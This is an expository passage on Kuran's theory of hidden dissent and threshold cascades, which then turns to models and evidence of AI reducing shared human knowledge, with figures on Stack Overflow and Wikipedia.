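In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran imagines a society of ten people whose thresholds for joining the public opposition are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0 dissents whatever anyone else does, so public opposition is 10%. That is below everyone else's threshold, so the other nine publicly support the government.

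Then one of the two people with a threshold of 20% has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and her threshold drops to 10%, so she joins the lone dissenter. Open opposition is now 20%, which is enough for the other person with a threshold of 20% to join. That raises opposition to 30%, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 30%. The process continues until nine people are dissenting and only the person with a threshold of 100% holds out.

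If the other person had needed 30% instead of 20%, dissent would have stopped at two people after the same encounter. An outside observer could not have told the two societies apart beforehand, because each had one dissenter in ten. Larger populations have the same problem. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe a version of Granovetter's threshold model in which groups of 100 people are drawn from the same population. Chance differences in who is in each group make cascades stall at very different points, even when the groups' average thresholds are nearly identical.

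All nine people keep dissenting even if the woman forgives the official, so the change outlasts its cause, as it did with the town's outcry over its bridge. Even under the original thresholds, all nine could have kept dissenting once they had started, and a false rumor that two people were already protesting would have been enough to start them.

Kuran measures this hidden instability as the size of the shift a revolution would bring minus the size of the push needed to start it, both as shares of the largest possible shift. Suppose everyone in two societies publicly supports the government. In the first, a push past 20% would carry the opposition to 100%, so the society's revolutionary potential is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. In the second, it would take a push past 50%, and the opposition would stop at 80%, so the potential is only 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3.

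### Eastern Europe in 1989

The political scientist Daniel Drezner was in East Berlin in the fall of 1989 and saw no sign that the regime was in trouble. In a column that freekorea.us reposted as *Daniel Drezner, on the fall of the Berlin Wall* (2014), he notes that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, put the number of activists in Leipzig at only a few hundred. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched through the city, and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

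On Kuran's account, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had lowered people's thresholds by making Soviet troops less likely to step in, and each country's success then lowered thresholds in the next. Large crowds also made joining safer. The activists the Stasi had counted had the lowest thresholds, and their number was a very poor guide to how many others would follow.

In early 1990, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. *Now out of Never* reports that 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% gave an unqualified yes. People tend to overstate how well they foresaw an event, so the true share who expected the revolution was probably even smaller.

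Participants are surprised because they know their own private preferences, and perhaps those of their family and close friends, but have no reliable way to judge everybody else's. Leaders have the same difficulty. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled Iran, Ayatollah Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Governments sometimes know more than their citizens. Communist Czechoslovakia polled its population, but the bulletin of results carried a reminder to researchers that its contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Even an honest poll of private preferences would not show how many others had to act before each person would.

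Evidence gathered after a revolution is a poor guide to how much dissent people were hiding before it, because supporters of the old order have good reason to say they were secretly against it. The New Republic's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a review of Kuran's 1995 book of that name, quotes a Hungarian who remarked a year after the revolution that it was impossible to find a Communist anywhere. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp has better data than most, and surveys he analyzed suggest that East German protesters overestimated their chances of changing the regime. This would help explain how the marches began, since optimism can have the same effect as the false rumor in the ten-person society. But the surveys date from 1990, when everyone already knew that the protesters had won.

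In *Explaining the Unexpected*, Walters and Howard (2014) offer a different explanation for why political scientists were surprised in 1989 and again by the Arab uprisings of 2011. They blame trends within the discipline that left scholars badly prepared to explain such events. This may well account for the political scientists' surprise, but it can't explain why the protesters were surprised too. The crowds' motives also remain unclear. An eyewitness wrote in The New York Review of Books that historians had since learned a great deal about the diplomacy of 1989 but little new about why people came out onto the streets.

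Kuran's theory is better at explaining why reversals are hard to predict than at showing that hidden dissent caused a particular reversal. It establishes that complete public agreement is weak evidence of hard lock-in. But most unpopular governments do not fall in any given year, and a society can have a lot of hidden dissent for decades without a cascade.

A reversal is also different from a correction, because people join a cascade when it becomes safe or advantageous, which may have little to do with whether the old belief was false. Some of the last to join may privately prefer what they are helping to overthrow. Kuran argues that new revolutionary governments suspect this, and that this suspicion helps explain why they so often turn on their own supporters. After 1979, Iran's universities stayed closed for two years while professors redesigned their courses, and the new constitution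 made criticism of Islam a punishable offense. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk, Kuran describes a slower reversal in Turkey. Decades of official secularism led religious people to hide their views, and their resentment helped bring Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to power. His government then became repressive itself, and support for secularism is growing again.

### From unspoken to unthought

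In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran argues that hidden dissent may eventually disappear. Because people take most of their views from others, an objection that nobody voices does not reach the next generation. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* gives the example of someone who has never heard that caste offends equality and so may never think of it. Kuran uses the scholar Mohammed Arkoun's terms to describe this change from "unthinkable" objections, which people dare not entertain openly, to "unthought" ones.

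This could also happen because people sometimes trust others' judgment more than their own and go along with them. The economist Eric Rasmusen (1996) points to this motive in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, though he finds it only loosely connected to the rest of Kuran's theory. If Eva takes her neighbors' public loyalty as evidence that the government is good, she may begin to doubt her own objections, and her neighbors may be reading her public loyalty the same way.

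In the earlier example, 90% of a country's people privately doubt the official history. Suppose half of the doubters tell their children, and all the other children grow up believing the official version. The share of doubters falls to 45% among the children, 23% among the grandchildren, and 6% two generations after that. But if 5% of the children whom nobody tells work out the objection for themselves, the share levels off at about 10%. Whether silence produces hard lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether people can rediscover the objection from their own experience.

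Sudden reversal can become much less likely long before all the doubters have died. If the person in Kuran's ten-person society whose threshold is 30% were replaced by someone who sincerely supports the government and would never join a protest, the encounter with the official would produce three dissenters instead of nine. Five others would still join a larger protest, but none of them would join until there was a fourth dissenter. Another incident could produce one, so the lock-in is still soft, but it has become harder to undo even though most people privately disagree with the consensus.

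### The dispute over caste

Kuran's main example of an objection becoming unthought is the Indian caste system. Doubters had good reason to keep quiet, because their community could expel them for breaking its rules. He argues that over many generations, their silence left even many people at the bottom of the hierarchy without the ideas they needed to reject it.

Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether Dalits, whom other castes treated as untouchable, accepted the caste system. Michael Moffatt observed that Dalit communities ranked one another in much the same way as other castes did, which he called replication. He took this as a sign that they shared the beliefs behind the system. Deliège (1992), in *Replication and consensus*, replies that this does not follow, because Dalits may use caste ideology to explain why the castes below them are inferior but do not accept their own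 position. *Replication Reconsidered* likewise rejects the view that prejudice among Dalits amounts to consent to the caste order.

Some people also objected openly. In verses traditionally attributed to him, Chokhamela, a fourteenth-century poet from an untouchable caste, asks how anybody can be pure if everyone is born in the same way. In 1927, B. R. Ambedkar led thousands of Dalits to drink from a public water tank that upper castes had kept them from using. Ambedkar had studied in New York and London, so outside ideas may have contributed to his campaign, but they can't explain Chokhamela's verses.

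This evidence fits the version of the example in which some people rediscover the objection. People harmed by caste experienced the reasons against it every day. Kuran's claim is more plausible for people who benefited from caste or were barely aware of its costs, since they had little reason to think of an objection that nobody raised. People also seem to have believed in caste, not just kept quiet out of prudence. *Caste in Stone* presents evidence that caste identities influence how people see themselves.

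It may be impossible to know how much of the historical acceptance of caste was sincere. A man who defers to his landlord may believe in caste or fear losing his job, and Kuran's own theory implies that an observer would see the same behavior either way. Caste lasted a very long time, but the record of dissent makes it a doubtful example of hard lock-in.

### Correcting a mistaken view of others

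Researchers can ask people today what they think in private and compare the answers with what people believe about one another. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this with 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In groups of about 30 from the same area, the men said anonymously whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room agreed. Although 87% agreed, about three quarters underestimated how many others did.

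The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 23% of the uninformed men chose the service, compared with 32% of the informed men. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the uninformed men's wives. The shares who had been to an interview were 6% and 1%. The difference in how many were working was not statistically significant.

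In Kuran's ten-person society, people learn that others share their views only after somebody dissents openly. The men in Riyadh learned this from an anonymous count, so nobody had to go first. They were also not risking prison, and signing up was fairly private, so the result may not carry over to opposing a government.

Visible dissent can discourage others from joining. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) told students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students planned to attend a democracy march. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt they were no longer needed. The march was legal and fairly safe, so protection in numbers probably mattered less than it did in Leipzig.

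### What AI might change

People may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a neighbor. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had participants talk about their health with a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer ran the interviewer were less afraid to disclose personal information than those who believed a person controlled it. The experiment predates modern chatbots and did not involve politics. It also suggests that people would be less open with a chatbot if they thought somebody might be reading.

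Voicing a doubt to a chatbot could help someone hold on to it, but it does not let other doubters know that they are not alone. In Kuran's ten-person society, all the hidden dissenters could confide in the same AI model while open opposition stayed at 10%. Like the Czechoslovak pollsters, the company running the model would then know more about private opinion than the public did. Publishing anonymous totals might have an effect like the one in Riyadh, but giving the names to the government would raise everyone's threshold.

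Evidence on monitoring comes mostly from China. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, compared social media posts that censors removed with those they left up. Posts that criticized the government were no more likely to be removed, but posts connected to collective action were. Kuran's theory would predict this of a government that fears cascades more than complaints. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The technology can identify people in a crowd, so being part of a large protest protects them less. But people may be just as discontented when they protest less, so monitoring may make public opinion even harder to judge, including for the government.

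AI models also learn from what people have been willing to write down. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained simple language-processing systems on two Chinese-language encyclopedias: Baidu Baike, which is subject to government censorship, and Wikipedia, which is not. The systems learned different associations for words such as "democracy", which those trained on Baidu Baike linked with more negative terms. A model that learned only from the public statements of a frightened population would have the same difficulty as a foreign visitor, and might tell someone with private doubts that nobody else shares them.

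Developers usually train large models on text from many countries and periods, including the writing of exiles and dissidents. A model could therefore reintroduce an objection that had vanished from a society, provided the government did not block the model or filter its answers. It would be most useful to people who already suspect something is wrong and ask about it. People who have never thought of the objection are unlikely to ask, so the model would have to raise it unprompted.

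## A model of collapsing shared knowledge

A society could also lose its ability to correct beliefs if AI advice left people too little reason to learn, even if no one hid what they thought. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen. The paper uses "knowledge collapse" to mean that a community's shared knowledge dwindles to nothing in the long run, even though everyone still gets accurate personal advice. The model tracks how accurately people understand a changing world, which limits how many of their errors they could notice, but not which beliefs they hold.

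### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

A doctor treating a fever needs general knowledge, such as which infections are going round and which drugs work against them. She also needs context-specific knowledge, such as the patient's symptoms and medical history. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is useless on its own, because even a perfect description of the symptoms won't help a doctor who has no idea what causes them.

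When a doctor works through a difficult case, she finds out what is wrong with the patient and gains a little knowledge about the disease that other doctors can use later. Her share of that wider benefit is tiny, so she makes the effort almost entirely for the patient.

In the model, AI supplies only context-specific advice. If it gives the doctor a likely diagnosis, she has less reason to work it out herself, and without that effort she doesn't make her small contribution to general knowledge. General knowledge, by contrast, encourages her to make the effort, because the more the profession knows about fevers, the more she can do with what she learns about a patient. Relying on the AI is reasonable for her, since the advice is good and saves her work, but the loss falls on later doctors.

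### Why an elasticity of 4 matters

The model measures the stock of general knowledge by its precision, X, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's best estimate. In each period, people's efforts add an amount E to the precision. The world then changes, which adds Σ² to the variance:

X(next) = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (X + E)]

Suppose Σ² is 0.25, X is 2 and people's efforts add 2. Precision rises to 4, so the variance is 0.25. Changes in the world add another 0.25 to the variance, and precision falls back to 2. This community has to double its precision in every period to keep X at 2.

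A community that knows less needs less new learning to maintain its knowledge. When X is small, the amount needed is roughly Σ² × X², so halving X cuts it to a quarter. But people who know less also have less reason to learn, so they put in less effort. Whether knowledge recovers depends on whether the amount of learning needed falls faster than their effort.

Whether knowledge recovers from a low level depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when the reward for a little more effort changes by 1%. At low levels of knowledge, this reward is proportional to the square root of X, so with an elasticity of ε, effort is proportional to X to the power ε/2. If the elasticity is 2, halving X halves effort but cuts the upkeep to a quarter, so effort more than covers the upkeep and knowledge grows back. If the elasticity is 6, halving X cuts effort to an eighth, which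 is too little to cover the upkeep, so knowledge keeps declining. Effort and upkeep fall at the same rate when the elasticity is 4.

When the elasticity is below 4, any community that starts with some knowledge ends up at the same stable level. More accurate AI lowers that level, toward zero as accuracy grows without limit, but the old level returns if people stop using the AI. AI therefore erodes knowledge at any elasticity, but above 4 people may be unable to get it back.

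Above 4, zero knowledge becomes a stable steady state. If the AI is not too accurate, a high level of knowledge is also stable, and a threshold separates the two. Communities that start above the threshold rise to the high level, and those that start below it sink toward zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate these levels for any real field. The figures in the table come from solving their equations with invented values, including an elasticity of 10. They express general knowledge as the chance that somebody gets the general part of a decision right. AI accuracy is the precision that the advice adds to what people know about their own case, and the benefit is the chance of getting both parts right, minus the cost of effort. (The other values are Σ² = 0.25, a precision of 0.5 about one's own case before any effort or advice, and 3 units of private and 60 units of shared precision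 when everybody makes one unit of effort.)

| AI accuracy | Threshold | Long-run knowledge from above the threshold | Long-run benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 30% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 89% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 87% | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 80% | 0.51 |
| Above 0.32 | None | Falls toward 0% | Falls toward 0 |

As the AI becomes more accurate, the threshold rises and the high level falls. They meet and disappear at an accuracy of about 0.32. Above that accuracy, every community moves toward collapse, whatever its starting level. The gains before that point are small because the advice mostly replaces people's own work. An AI with an accuracy of 0.2 adds 0.2 to what people know about their own cases, but what they find out for themselves drops from 0.32 to 0.15.

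At an accuracy of 0.3, the last step before collapse, people are still slightly better off than they would be with no AI, and four in five still get the general part right. A government that watched only how well people's decisions turned out would see little reason to worry.

### When knowledge can recover

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the threshold rises with AI accuracy. Their result can also be used to work out which losses a society could reverse, although they don't use it that way. The answer depends on both the current threshold and the lower one that would apply if nobody had AI advice. In the example with an accuracy of 0.2, these thresholds are 49% and 30%.

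A community whose knowledge is at 60% will recover to 87% without help, even if its people keep using the AI. At 40%, knowledge will keep falling for as long as the community uses an AI that accurate, but it would recover if people switched to a much less accurate one or stopped using AI. The loss is soft if they are willing to make that change. At 25%, knowledge would not recover even without the AI, because people know too little for learning to seem worth the effort. The loss is then hard unless they get help from outside.

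A recoverable community can become unrecoverable even if the AI improves no further. Starting at 40%, the example community takes about 15 periods to sink below 30%, and withdrawing the AI any time before then would let it recover. A period has no fixed length in the model, so people would have 15 years to act if a period is a year, or several centuries if it is a working generation. When the AI's accuracy is above 0.32, no level of knowledge is safe while people use the AI, but the 30% boundary still separates communities that could recover without it from those that could not.

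Better sharing of knowledge helps too, because it lowers both thresholds. Doubling the number of people who pool what they learn would lower the no-AI threshold in the example from 30% to 27%. This would rescue a community at 28% but not one at 25%, which would have to get knowledge from elsewhere. The model divides the population into "islands" that share knowledge only internally. Another island could not provide the missing knowledge, because the islands are identical and collapse together.

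The model assumes that all general knowledge goes out of date at the same rate, which is reasonable for knowledge of current infections but not for anatomy. If a real society stopped learning medicine for a century, its knowledge of infections would be out of date, but the anatomy books in its libraries would still be accurate.

### A moratorium, then a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a policy in two phases. A regulator would first suppress AI advice entirely, so people have to learn for themselves, until the stock of knowledge is safely above the threshold. It would then allow AI again but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that gives people the greatest long-run benefit, adding random noise to the advice if necessary. A community that already knows enough can skip the first phase.

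In the example, the best AI accuracy is about 0.2. Suppose a community uses an AI with an accuracy of 0.3 and its shared knowledge has sunk to 40%. Two periods without AI would raise that knowledge to 51%, just above the 49% threshold for an accuracy of 0.2. If AI accuracy were then capped at 0.2, shared knowledge would eventually reach 87%.

The proof that this policy is optimal assumes that the community starts above the no-AI threshold, so it doesn't cover a community at 25%, which is below it. There, a moratorium would deprive people of AI advice without stopping the decline in knowledge.

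The policy also harms the people who live through it. When the example community gives up its AI, the benefit per person drops at once from about 0.25 to 0.21. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so a temporary loss does not count, however long it lasts. This measure therefore leaves out the harm to a patient who gets the wrong treatment during the moratorium. The cap has a disadvantage too, since it permanently gives people worse advice than the AI could provide so that they keep learning for one another's benefit.

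Enforcement may be even harder. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that no developer wants to degrade its own product, that accuracy is hard to define, and that countries with the best AI have little interest in an international limit. They think limits could work within particular professions, some of which already restrict how their members give advice. A regulator would also have to know roughly where the thresholds lie, and nobody has measured them.

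Kallel and El Louadi prefer to strengthen the institutions that collect and check human knowledge, such as professional bodies, open repositories and universities. In the model, better pooling of knowledge always raises welfare, and it doesn't require making AI worse. However, pooling through a fast-updating AI or a single global one can backfire, as in the aggregation model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

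### People who would keep learning anyway

Everyone in the model is alike, lives for one period and learns only for private benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts, who have built up their judgment over decades and now work to pass it on. Robbins draws on anthropological research on grandmothers, who in every human population studied stay productive long after their fertile years and help keep their descendants alive. AI advice does not remove an expert's reason to teach, because she isn't teaching to solve a problem of her own.

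Such people would keep adding general knowledge at a steady rate even if everyone else stopped learning. Robbins argues that zero knowledge would then no longer be a steady state. The contribution could be very small. In the example with an AI accuracy of 0.2, a constant contribution of about 0.5% of what a healthy community produces is enough to remove the trap, so even a community with almost no knowledge would eventually climb back to the high level. At an accuracy of 0.4, where the original model predicts collapse, the same contribution would hold knowledge at about 37%. That is a very poor state, but people could recover from it by giving up the AI.

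This is the strongest objection to the idea that collapse would be permanent, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt a large decline. It also assumes a continuing supply of experts. Today's older doctors trained when they had to work out diagnoses themselves. If their students rely on AI from the start, there may be nobody with the same judgment to replace them in forty years, and the flow that Robbins describes would shrink after all.

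### How strongly effort responds

An elasticity of 4 means that a 10% cut in the reward for learning would reduce effort by about a third. That is a far stronger response than most estimates of how people's working hours respond to pay. But those estimates may be a poor guide to learning effort, because it is much easier to stop thinking about a question than to change one's working hours, particularly when an answer is already on the screen.

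The answer probably varies by field. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have to meet licensing requirements and can be sued for mistakes, which keeps them learning whether or not it is worth the effort in a particular case. A hobbyist fixing a bicycle has no such obligation. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the center that published the model, says that where learning is "sticky", as it is for these professionals, AI erodes collective knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

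The critical value also depends on how closely private and shared learning are linked. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which contributions to general knowledge are proportional to effort raised to a power β. The trap then requires an elasticity above 4 ÷ β. If β is 0.5, halving effort reduces contributions by only about 29%, and the elasticity must exceed 8.

Kallel and El Louadi call the elasticity the model's "unmeasured linchpin" and suggest estimating it by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times. But they define it as how much effort falls as the AI becomes more accurate, while the critical value of 4 applies to how much effort responds to its reward. In the worked example, at an accuracy of 0.2, an elasticity of 10 by the original definition is only about 0.8 by theirs. A researcher who measured 0.8 and compared it with 4 would wrongly conclude that there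 was no trap. Field evidence that people contribute less to sites such as Stack Overflow does not show whether there is a trap, since knowledge declines at any elasticity.

Kallel and El Louadi also say the model's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will get worse, because AI learns from the knowledge that people have stopped producing. That may well happen, but in the original equations the AI's accuracy never changes, and people lose out because they no longer know enough to use good advice. If AI stayed accurate, that would therefore be evidence against Kallel and El Louadi's version of the model but not against the original.

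Kallel and El Louadi are more convincing when they say that people may put the effort AI saves them into harder problems, and that AI may help them publish what they learn. A doctor who would never have had time to write up an unusual case might do so if a model drafted the report. The original model leaves out both possibilities. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people have raised similar alarms since Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory. This history is a reason for some skepticism about the current alarm, although they acknowledge that AI can draw conclusions for people, whereas writing stored conclusions people had already drawn.

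Other models also predict damage from AI assistance. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people's ability to adapt collapses once AI use passes a critical level, even though they may finish their current tasks faster. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), people choose between working, relying on AI and doing nothing, and the harm depends partly on how much AI models deteriorate when they train on AI output. These results add only a little support, because the models all assume that people can let AI replace their own effort, so their agreement is not fully independent.

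### AI that makes discoveries

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is now false in some fields. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a new algorithm for a famous computer science problem, which asks whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of the choices. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve this problem must grow exponentially with the number of choices. Many researchers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, 2026, with no human input.

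This discovery added to general knowledge and corrected a belief that many experts shared, so AI can contribute to error correction as well as discourage people from it. The discovery still drew on human work, since the paper cites 92 earlier publications. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation, but the site that hosts the paper lists human understanding of it as "some parts". People can use an algorithm they don't fully understand, but they are less able to use it to spot mistakes in related work than an algorithm they do understand.

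Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated discoveries of this kind. They note that AI can produce real novelty where a computer can verify the results, as in games and formal proofs. The proof of the 3-SAT result is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One extension of their model adds a constant flow of such knowledge, which they call synthetic data, and this keeps knowledge from ever falling to zero. But for any given flow, more accurate advice still lowers the level at which knowledge settles.

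This extension's weak point is that it holds the flow of discoveries constant while AI's advice improves. The progress that has made AI a better adviser has also made it a better researcher, so the two should probably rise together. Acemoglu and colleagues let AI's ability to pool human knowledge grow with its accuracy, and find that collapse still follows unless pooling improves fast enough. Effort falls exponentially as advice becomes more accurate, so pooling would have to grow exponentially, and faster than effort falls, to prevent collapse. They do not test whether discoveries that grow with accuracy would prevent it.

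In the example, with an accuracy of 0.4, discoveries by AI would have to supply about four fifths of the general knowledge that people produce on their own to keep people at the 90% they reach without AI. AI may already be able to do this in parts of mathematics. It would be much harder in a field such as nursing, where someone has to try a new idea on patients and report the results honestly because a computer can't check it.

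## Evidence on independent human knowledge production

Websites keep counts of their visitors and posts, so researchers can partly check whether people contribute less public knowledge when AI answers their questions. Most studies count readers or contributors, but the number of new facts or observations people record matters most for reversibility. A website can keep all its readers after people stop adding facts, and losing half of them doesn't remove the facts already there. In the river example, the town could recover from its false belief because residents kept measuring the depth, however few people read the measurements.

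### Questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) provided the first strong evidence of its decline. The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Two of the sites cover mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time. The other two serve programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable.

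The study uses difference-in-differences, which assumes that all five sites would have changed by similar proportions without ChatGPT. Suppose weekly posts fall from 100 to 70 on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 90 on the other sites. Stack Overflow would presumably have fallen to 90 without ChatGPT, so the estimated effect is a decrease of 1 − 70 ÷ 90, or about 22%.

The effect averaged 15% over the first six months and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average was 10%, with weaker statistical evidence. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions, and some mathematicians presumably used ChatGPT too.

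Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, but they then fell to 40,000 within six months, as much as in the previous three years. Posts about the most widely used programming languages also tended to fall more. ChatGPT had the most training text on those languages, so one would expect this if people were asking it instead. General annoyance with the site wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

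The votes that posts received barely changed, so the decline was not limited to bad posts. Relative to the comparison sites, posts by first-time users fell by 8%, posts by users with up to 100 previous posts by about 22%, and posts by more prolific users by about 15%. Experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found a similar overall decline but a sharp drop among new users, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

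In a later study, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Reputation on the site depends on other users' votes, so high-reputation users are not necessarily the most prolific, and this result may be compatible with the earlier ones.

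The decline since then has been enormous. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow had 969 new questions in September 2026, down 99% from 109,120 in November 2022. The monthly figures are inexact. The database leaves out deleted questions, so counts for past months can shrink, but the count for June 2026 rose from 1,076 when checked in August to 1,705 in October, for unclear reasons. An error of that size would barely change the overall decline.

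The main rival explanation is unfriendly moderation, as the site's moderators had a reputation for closing beginners' questions. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or marked down without explanation. But if questions had kept falling at their 2016–2022 rate of about 8% a year, there would have been roughly 80,000 in September 2026. Moderation may still have made the collapse worse. When fewer experts answer, fewer people ask, so AI could have pushed an already weakened site past a tipping point.

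Nobody can repeat the original comparison, because good models have since become available in Russia and China, and models have become much better at mathematics. The four comparison sites therefore no longer show what would have happened without AI.

*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counts questions with an accepted answer, one that the asker has marked as solving the problem. This is a closer measure of knowledge than the number of questions asked, because an accepted answer often records a small observation, that somebody ran the code and it worked. The count fell 26%, from 212,775 before ChatGPT to 157,187 after it, although this comparison doesn't separate out any decline that would have happened anyway.

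Programmers presumably still solve most of these problems with a chatbot's help. But as Cornelißen points out, the solution then stays in one person's chat history. Nobody else can find it later or add a comment that it stopped working in a newer version of the software.

Stack Overflow disputes the gloomier accounts. In a reply reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says 64% of respondents to its latest survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), though people who had stopped using the site were probably less likely to respond. The share of advanced questions may well have risen, but their number almost certainly hasn't, because if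 even 1% of questions in November 2022 were advanced, that month had more advanced questions than September 2026 had questions of any kind.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia's readership has also fallen, but much less sharply. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia, reported that human pageviews were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. According to Pew Research Center, a US research organization, the foundation blamed generative AI and AI summaries in search results. In its 2026–27 plan, the foundation describes the decline as a structural shift that it does not expect to pass.

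The pattern of losses only partly fits that explanation. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 articles on important subjects in eight languages and compared their views in 2016–2019 with those in the year to March 2026. Total views fell by 26%. Articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85%, while articles about people and places lost less than 10% in half the languages. Chatbots are good at explaining theorems, so these differences are roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing Wikipedia.

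But English Wikipedia lost the least, 15%, although English speakers have had the best models and have used them heavily. Spanish and Portuguese lost the most. Villa thinks AI is probably the largest cause but also points to social media, apps and changes in Google's search results. The comparison starts years before ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effects of these causes. A contributor to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, argues that younger people were already reading fewer encyclopedia articles and that AI has only sped this up.

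*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI. The team included Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar, who also developed the knowledge-collapse model. For each of 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020, they had GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, write an article with the same title. A program then scored how similar the two versions were. If ChatGPT replaces Wikipedia, the articles it can imitate should lose more readers than the ones it can't.

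For articles up to six months old, monthly views per article in the similar group fell by about 29,000 relative to the dissimilar group after ChatGPT's release. Monthly edits per article fell by about 7 on the same comparison, but this was not significant at the 5% level. For articles older than ten months, there was no clear effect on edits.

These results are weaker evidence of a decline than they first appear. Activity on the similar articles hardly changed, and the gap opened mainly because activity on the dissimilar ones rose. ChatGPT may have held back growth in activity on the similar articles, but something else may have drawn people to the dissimilar ones. The new articles are also an unusual test because GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, before any article in the six-month group after ChatGPT's release was created.

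Other studies of editing are mostly reassuring. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, compared Wikipedia in six languages spoken mainly in countries where ChatGPT was available and six spoken mainly in countries where it was not. Visits grew more slowly where ChatGPT was available, but neither use nor editing dropped significantly. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which covers 25 years of English Wikipedia, found an immediate fall in engagement when ChatGPT came out. But it found no lasting change in trend on the pages where editors discuss articles and set policy, beyond what changes in article editing would predict.

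Recruitment is a greater concern. The Signpost reports that new Wikipedia registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. This can go on for years before the shortage of newcomers shows. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation fears lower traffic will make this worse, since volunteers and donors usually start out as readers. The registration figures start long before ChatGPT, though, so AI can't be the original cause.

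Even a serious loss of Wikipedia editors would affect error correction only indirectly, because Wikipedia forbids original research and its editors compile facts that other people have already published. Without them, a correction would reach fewer people, but somebody could still notice the error and publish the correction elsewhere.

### Publishers and search summaries

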